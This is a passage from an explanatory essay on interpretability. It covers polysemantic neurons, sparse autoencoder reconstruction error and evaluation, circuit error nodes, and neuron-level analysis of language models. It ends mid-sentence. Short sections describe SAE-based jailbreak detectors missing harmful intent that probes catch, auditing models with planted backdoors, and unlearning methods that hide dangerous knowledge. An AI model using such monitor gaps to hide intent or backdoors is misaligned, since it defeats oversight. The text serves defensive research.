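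### Neurons that grow into nearby meanings

Cammarata doesn't think every neuron has a single simple property. He explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings close to its existing ones during training. He followed one language-model neuron whose response spread from the letters "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 gives an image example that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads along separate branches to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli. Someone who compared only the flowers and the broccoli might think the neuron's meanings were unrelated.

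To support this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. Watching a neuron develop is more informative than making up an explanation of its final state, because the order of events can contradict that explanation. But this is still observation, and someone has to judge which meanings count as close. Dogs are close to rapeseed only because some photographs show dogs in fields. If such links are allowed, a short chain can connect almost any two things in ImageNet.

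Neuron 221 in BERT shows how easily a theme can appear in a selected set of examples. A randomized control could show how much the chains mean. Researchers could shuffle the stages of development between many neurons, then ask people who don't know which histories are real to rate how naturally each stage leads to the next. If the shuffled histories seemed nearly as natural as the real ones, the branching account would have little support.

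The two theories also predict that different kinds of features will share a neuron. Under superposition, these features should rarely occur together, because then they seldom interfere. Under recursive generalization, they should be similar or otherwise related. One could measure the similarity and co-occurrence of features that share each neuron and compare them with random pairs. Cats and cars fit the first theory well, but they fit the second only if the V shape is confirmed.

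Nearby meanings can still be a problem for someone who wants to read the network. When the "iy" neuron is active, a later neuron that receives only this activation can't distinguish "diy" from "do it yourself". Two neurons with five meanings each still have 25 possible relations between them, even if the meanings have a common history, although they may be easier to understand as a group. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. This is probably part of what he had in mind.

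### A redesigned network and a squeezed layer

Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Small versions had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

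This is a real experimental change, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network of that size must have a tangled last layer. But the tools changed between the two counts as well as the architecture. Cammarata also says that weak tools had made the late layers look worse than they were, and 雷峰网 reports that newer tools make even the original network much more readable. Finding out how much of the improvement came from the architecture would require rating both networks with both sets of tools.

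"Easy to interpret" is also a judgement about pictures and doesn't measure what the network does. A figure of 99 per cent would mean more if the raters did not know which network they were looking at and also rated random directions from the same layer. Ablation would test causation. If a last-layer neuron detects sports cars, ablating it should lower the scores for sports cars more than those for vans or dogs.

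In another experiment, Cammarata reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the information later layers receive about the image must pass through those ten neurons. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, one might expect to see it here. According to 雷峰网, all ten were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected most kinds of circle.

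Cammarata predicted that related features would merge, so the result counts in his favour. But it may be a weaker test than the 48-fold reduction suggests. Superposition helps only when features are rare, and curves and edges occur in nearly every photograph. In the three-feature calculation above, sharing stops being worthwhile once each feature is active more than a third of the time. Merged curve detectors in a squeezed early layer could therefore be consistent with a theory of superposition in which rare objects share neurons in later layers. A more direct test would be to squeeze a late layer in the same way and check whether unrelated objects end up sharing neurons.

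Even if a network's neurons are orderly, other parts of the network could still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in a transformer's residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and because the residual stream needs compression much more. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while directions still overlap in the vectors that pass between them. He also extends his argument to the neurons of large language models, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

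## What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum almost never matches the original vector exactly. Someone who interprets the directions but ignores this reconstruction error is explaining a somewhat different network from the one that produced the behaviour.

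### Encoder, decoder and loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard design. For an activation x, an encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),

and a decoder computes the reconstruction

x̂ = Dz + b,

where E and D are matrices of weights and b and c are lists of constants. The entries of z are called latents, and there are usually many times more of them than there are entries in x. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. When a latent is above zero, it adds its direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, and a label for it needs the same evidence as a label for a neuron.

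Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero with a strength set by λ. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents.

The sparsity penalty alone causes some reconstruction error, because it shrinks the latents. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length 1, should have the value a. Minimizing (a − z)² + λz over the latent's actual value z gives z = a − λ/2, so with a = 1 and λ = 0.2 the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty.

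In every version the activation is the reconstruction plus an error,

x = x̂ + e.

Suppose we add a third neuron, which equals 2 whenever the text is a question, to the earlier pair that both respond to French and to legal text. An SAE has learned two directions, (3, 1, 0) for "French" and (1, 3, 0) for "legal". A French legal question gives x = (4, 4, 2). Both latents equal 1, so the reconstruction is (4, 4, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 2). The error accounts for only 4/36, or 11 per cent, of the activation's squared length, but it contains all the information about whether the text is a question.

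### How "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

To measure how much the network depends on the error, researchers usually replace x with x̂ while the model runs and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Many papers convert the result to a percentage called loss recovered, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write as

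1 − (L_SAE − L_clean)/(L_zero − L_clean).

L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, the score is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97 per cent.

That score is high mostly because almost any reconstruction looks good against this baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. The result is about as bad as giving every token the same probability, which means a loss of about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Against a milder baseline with a loss of 5.0, such as replacing each activation with the average, the same SAE scores 1 − 0.3/3, or 90 per cent. A much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would also score 90 per cent against the original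 baseline of 12.0.

Gao and colleagues suggest replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

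Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 is then equivalent to dividing the compute by (2.3/2.0)²⁰, or about 16. The SAE that recovered 97 per cent of the loss would therefore leave the model with the same loss as one trained with about 6 per cent of the original's compute.

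Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that many people outside the field don't realize how much performance a model loses when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, partly because papers report loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq guesses that most SAEs reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with between 1 and 10 per cent of the original compute, but found most papers' scores hard to convert to compute.

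The compute figure can mislead too. It depends on a scaling curve that is hard to estimate, and matching a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the features are missing. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still write fluent text. Like loss recovered, the figure is an average over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words. If a model needs what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct only to notice a bug in a long program, neither number will change much. To find out which abilities the altered model has lost, researchers would have to test it on particular tasks.

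The damage also grows when researchers insert SAEs at several layers at once, because each SAE receives activations that earlier SAEs have distorted. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, 2026) inserted an SAE at one layer of Llama-3-8B at a time and found that the rest of the model amplified errors from early layers more than errors from late ones. In GPT-2 small, amplification depended much less on the layer.

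Changing the model can reduce the damage. Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark kept an SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, which cut the loss of performance from inserting the SAE by 30 to 55 per cent, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. This is useful to someone who plans to run the model with the SAE inside it, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to explain the original model, because the SAE now describes a slightly different one.

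### Errors that matter more than noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, asked whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. For each activation in GPT-2 small, Gurnee measured the distance from x to x̂, then replaced x with a random point at the same distance. To compare the effects on the next-token probabilities, Gurnee used the KL divergence,

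Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability of a token in the untouched model, q is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over all tokens. This measure catches changes that loss can miss. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 before and after a change, its contribution to the loss stays the same even if every other probability is different.

Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions of the residual stream changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. Errors building up over a passage didn't fully explain the gap either, because replacing the activation at a single token still caused more than twice the divergence that a random point did. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much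 as a random point, but many others changed them far more. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

One possible explanation is that random points make an unfair comparison. If real activations use only some of the available dimensions, the model may mostly ignore the others, where much of a random error would lie. A small error changes the KL divergence roughly in proportion to its squared length. Suppose GPT-2 responds equally to m of the 768 dimensions and ignores the rest, and the SAE's errors lie entirely within the m. The expected ratio of the KL divergence from an SAE error to that from a random error of the same length is then 768/m. A ratio of 4.5 requires m to be about 170, which doesn't seem implausible.

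Later results support this explanation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-up studies found that the gap disappeared when the comparison error pointed along the difference between two real activations. "Pathological" therefore looks too strong, since SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as other changes of the same size along directions that real activations use. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave the errors out, because it means they don't behave like random noise.

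### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues then looked for structure in the error. They used publicly available SAEs and about 247,000 activations from two sizes of Gemma 2 and from Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from each activation x to its error e. On held-out activations, the map accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar regression to predict the squared length of the error usually accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in that length.

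If an SAE has failed to learn some direction w of length 1, its error will contain (w·x)w. This is a linear function of x, so a linear map can recover it. In the small example above, the map only has to copy the third neuron. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large parts of activation space. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so it was not just undoing shrinkage.

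The remaining error, which no linear map predicts, is harder to explain and perhaps harder to remove. With L0 fixed, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as the dictionaries grew. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error separately, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from a single starting SAE, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn.

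When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. This intervention shows that both parts affect the model's behaviour, which the regressions alone, like any probe, could not show.

O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A larger dictionary, or one trained on more relevant text, might add the rest. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variation than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. They also left less linearly predictable error. This shows that the contents of the error depend partly on which texts the researchers chose. It doesn't show that the approach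 would work for a general-purpose chatbot, because a specialized dictionary should do better on its own subject and exam questions are more uniform than ordinary text.

### A wrong dictionary that reconstructs better

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is right. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly using one latent, without explaining anything.

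The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose a network has two true features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are active on 80 per cent of inputs, only the first on 10 per cent, and only the second on the other 10 per cent. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

| Activation | Share of inputs | Squared error with the true directions | Squared error with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, 0) |
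|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The second dictionary merges two features into one direction and has no direction for the second feature alone. Its average error is still one sixteenth of the true dictionary's, so training would produce it instead of the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this in a larger artificial setting, with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active at a time. When they limited the SAE to an average of five active latents at a time, it learned mixtures of the features, with a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE they built from the true directions, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when this limit is too low, the true dictionary is not a local optimum, so an SAE that starts there will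 move away from it during training.

With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned all 50 features exactly. With L0 set to 18, it learned many of them correctly and mixed others. So the result undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, but it doesn't show that SAEs fail in general. Researchers usually plot the error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lowest error, which would lead them to reject the true dictionary whenever L0 was too low.

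Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, or whether one exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the value at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. In their artificial data, this value matched the true L0, and in Gemma-2-2b, SAEs with this L0 performed best on a probing test. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

Raising L0, however, can make rare latents less stable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents active on a text stay active when someone rewords it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and raised k from 32 to 128. In the largest dictionaries, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. But across all dictionary sizes, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Rare latents often rank only just inside the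 top k, so a slight change can push them out. Some may track wording rather than meaning and should switch off when the wording changes, but that wouldn't explain why they switch off more often as k grows. A developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would get the less stable dictionary.

### Convincing latents from random weights

Another common argument for SAEs is that their latents make sense to people. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control that had exposed the problem with saliency maps. They made random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the residual streams of both the trained and random models. A language model wrote an explanation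 for each of 100 latents per SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They also overlapped when Heap and colleagues used Pythia's initial weights. Smaller models showed a clearer gap. As a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

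That control suggests that the convincing latents come from the input words, which random layers scramble but don't erase, as the probes on random BERT showed. An SAE can therefore still assign a latent to the word "whale", and "responds to the word whale" is then an accurate explanation even though the model has learned nothing about whales. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

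So the trained models did contain something that the random ones lacked, but the standard score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what training adds. However, a high average score does not show that an SAE has found learned features.

### Partly random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues randomized the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomized the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

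- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary's directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. The decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

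The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAE on every test. In one comparison it explained 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE. In another, explanations of its latents were right 88 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent. It did as well or better on a test of causal editing. In that test, the researchers transferred latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about the language spoken there.

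The 0.8 limit is loose, so these results don't show that learning the directions barely matters. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Each direction in the soft-frozen dictionary could therefore move a long way towards a real feature, so it would be misleading to call the finished dictionary random.

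The fully frozen versions are a better test of what random parts can do. They were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58 and 60 per cent of the variation, and also worse at causal editing, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But on a test of how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, the frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at 70 per cent in one comparison, and the frozen encoder reached 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance, so finding one is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

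Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. SAEs with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ greatly in what they find. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. Real features are probably correlated, unlike these artificial ones, so the percentages won't carry over to language models.

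The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Other evidence supports the criticism. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and found that two of its measures should not be used and that others gave noisier results than researchers had assumed.

### Detecting harmful requests

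It is hard to tell whether a dictionary is right, but researchers can test whether it is useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation.

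The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, and these did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The type of probe was the same, so the difference must come from the reconstruction error. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, and a safety team that looked only at its latents might have missed dangerous requests that a linear probe on x would catch.

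Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the pattern across several projects than to one disappointing task, which they did not think was enough to abandon SAEs. That pattern included other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering them. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. The team reduced its work on improving SAEs. Later that year Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where progress can be measured directly.

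The main defence of SAEs is that they suggest hypotheses, and Smith and colleagues found them fairly helpful for this. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, and the SAE latents revealed accidental differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have separated the examples by formatting rather than harmfulness, so the researchers removed these differences. The ordinary probe's success therefore depended partly on the SAE. The researchers remained optimistic about using SAEs to investigate unexplained model failures and to suggest patterns in collections of text.

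Even here, simpler methods may do as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that SAEs looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor data, but then got similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage that disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

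An SAE with a large reconstruction error can still help generate hypotheses, which is much less demanding than giving a complete account of a model. It can point to a bracket that nobody had thought of, and a researcher can then add and remove brackets to see if the model's answers change. The error matters little if the test uses the real model, but it matters a great deal when someone concludes that the model isn't representing something because the SAE doesn't show it. If no latent for deception is active, the model may not be representing deception, or the dictionary may have missed the relevant direction.

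### Error nodes in circuit studies

Circuit studies need to account for the error more directly, because they claim to show how one part of a model influences another. Many now use latents instead of neurons or attention heads as the parts. Suppose a later part of the model reads the activation x through a list of weights u. Since x is the reconstruction plus the error,

u·x = u·b + Σ zⱼ(u·dⱼ) + u·e,

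where zⱼ is the value of latent j and dⱼ is its direction. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one latent. The last term is the contribution of everything the SAE has left out, and a researcher can include it in the circuit as a separate part called an error node.

For example, u might determine whether a later latent for "refuse this request" becomes active. Three earlier latents contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, the constant u·b is zero and the error contributes −2.5. The total is −0.5, so the latent stays inactive. If the researcher drops the error node, the total becomes 2.0, and the diagram shows a clear chain of reasons for a refusal that never happens. Keeping the node gives the right result and shows that the largest single influence is unexplained.

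Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, follow this approach. Each graph traces how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The graphs use transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the outputs of MLP blocks from their inputs. Each graph has nodes for the active latents, the input tokens and the most likely outputs. It also has an error node for each layer and token position, which holds the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict. Adding these errors makes the graph's calculation match the real model's on that prompt.

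Arrows lead out of the error nodes but never into them. If information travels from a latent in layer 5 through the error at layer 10 to a latent in layer 15, the graph shows the second latent depending on an unexplained source and omits its link to the first. The reader can at least see that something is missing. If the researcher removes the error nodes to make the diagram tidier, the reader can no longer see this, and the inaccuracy grows with every layer because each later latent responds to inputs that the model never produced.

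Error nodes can also make a circuit look better than it is. If a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit but leaves the error nodes in place, part of the faithfulness score comes from activity that nobody has explained. Reporting the score with and without error nodes, along with the share of the output they account for, would be more informative. The error nodes' values also come from a single prompt. Changing an early latent will change the real errors in later layers, but the graph holds them at their old values, so its predictions need to be checked by making the same change in the full model.

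Engels and colleagues note that circuit analysis currently relies on large noise terms, and they tried to trace the source of the error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model could predict at most about 10 per cent of the error.

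## Neurons in language models as units of analysis

A model's own neurons have no reconstruction error, because the network computes with them directly. Researchers still turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons in language models had seemed nearly impossible to describe. Several studies published in 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to describe than they had seemed, and that the apparent difficulty came partly from how researchers had measured them.

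### The evidence from 2023

Cammarata cites two results from 2023 that made neurons look hopeless as units of analysis. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a blind rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model out of 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis for at least half of the neurons. One neuron in a model of this kind responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons, found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

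Both results concern real MLP neurons, but in weak models. A one-layer model may be a poor guide to larger ones because it has no later neurons that could use context to resolve an ambiguous activation. OpenAI's explanations left out the neurons' effects on the output. Some other well-known evidence, such as the changing themes of neuron 221 in BERT, did not concern MLP neurons.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though many researchers took polysemantic neurons as a sign of it. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Someone who labelled these neurons one at a time would get both labels wrong, so evidence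 against superposition doesn't by itself make neurons the right units.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

Circuit studies had given researchers another reason to avoid neurons, because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far more parts than circuits made of SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this gap to earlier comparisons' use of an MLP block's output, W₂h, instead of its activations, h.

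If only one neuron matters, with activation 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1), the block outputs (1, −0.6, 1.6, 0.2). A circuit built from activations then needs one unit, while a circuit built from outputs needs all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, each neuron writes to 4,096 entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. No such nonlinearity acts on the separate entries of the output.

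They tested the idea on subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs the opening of a sentence with a copy whose subject differs in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The metric is the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each of four sentence types, they chose units using 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. They measured faithfulness with mean ablation, and also ablated the circuit while keeping the rest, which should leave no preference for the right verb if the circuit contains everything relevant. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs, but SAE latents still did somewhat better than either.

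The remaining gap came from the way they ranked the units. A model has too many neurons to ablate one at a time, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. Arora and colleagues had started with Integrated Gradients, a method that also produces saliency maps. They replaced it with a method called RelP, which scores a neuron as

Δa × ∂m/∂a,

where Δa is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two inputs and m is the logit difference. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model, in which every nonlinear step has become a linear one that gives the same result on that input.

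For example, Llama's neurons use the nonlinearity SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the slope at that point, 1.09, gives 2.18, which is too high. RelP instead treats σ as fixed at 0.88, and multiplying the input by 0.88 gives the correct 1.76.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and neurons did as well as SAE latents. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so mistakes in the simplified copy could not inflate the scores. The comparison somewhat favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include error nodes. Experiments on two sizes of Gemma 2 also supported this conclusion.

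The 200 neurons account for the choice between forms like "is" and "are" in template sentences, which is a small part of what the model does when it reads them. The ablations also applied to only one kind of unit at a time, so the model's attention heads were still intact when the neuron circuit was tested. A circuit can also be small even if none of its neurons has a meaning that a person could write down. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a second task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

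### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

In Llama, Qwen and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two parts,

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the block's input and g and u are two lists of weights. The first part works as a gate. When g·x is strongly negative, the gate is close to zero and the neuron does almost nothing. When the gate is open, the second part can make the activation positive or negative. With g·x = 4 and u·x = −2, the activation is 3.93 × −2, or about −7.9. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles.

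The neuron then adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of output weights. It may respond to many kinds of text, but what it adds is always a positive or negative multiple of w. A neuron can therefore seem less coherent when described by the text that activates it than when described by its output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", but an automated description of when it activates does not mention the name. The neuron's activation is only negative when its gate is open, so "John" corresponds to the direction −w, and someone who examined only w would have been looking in the wrong direction.

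Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, so it doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have only one meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons without being encoded arbitrarily.

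Shone and Dunlap's readings depend on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what a direction in the middle of a model tends to make the model output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how each output changes with each input, and the lens uses the average of many such tables. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt this average. They improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate table to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. A lens reading also describes an average tendency, so "John" may be the right reading of a neuron's output even if later layers use that output differently in a particular sentence. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with switching neurons off are therefore an important check.

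A second piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether such neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the examples that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and lens readings, without training on labelled data. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. SAE latents have given similar results. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

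Neurons have a practical advantage for studying what fine-tuning has changed. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, so the two can be compared directly, whereas an SAE trained on the original may fit the new model badly. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models with deliberately planted behaviours, including backdoors, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover them. They also used neurons to study methods meant to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from a model, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

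### Predicting and imitating a neuron

A more direct way to test whether neurons can be described is to write the descriptions and see what can be predicted from them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, does this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

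Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A neuron's influence comes mostly from its strongest positive activations, above the 97th percentile, and its strongest negative ones, below the 3rd.

A 2.9 per cent rise is small but not negligible. Under the scaling rule assumed earlier for the SAE example, it is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.029²⁰, or about 1.8, though Qwen's own scaling curve may differ. As with SAEs, the average could also hide damage to a rare ability.

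They then grouped each neuron's activations by function. They traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike, and called each distinct pattern a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", a rater could reasonably say that the neuron responds to two unrelated topics or that it detects a spelling. Tracing the circuits gives the rater evidence beyond the list of topics.

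Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

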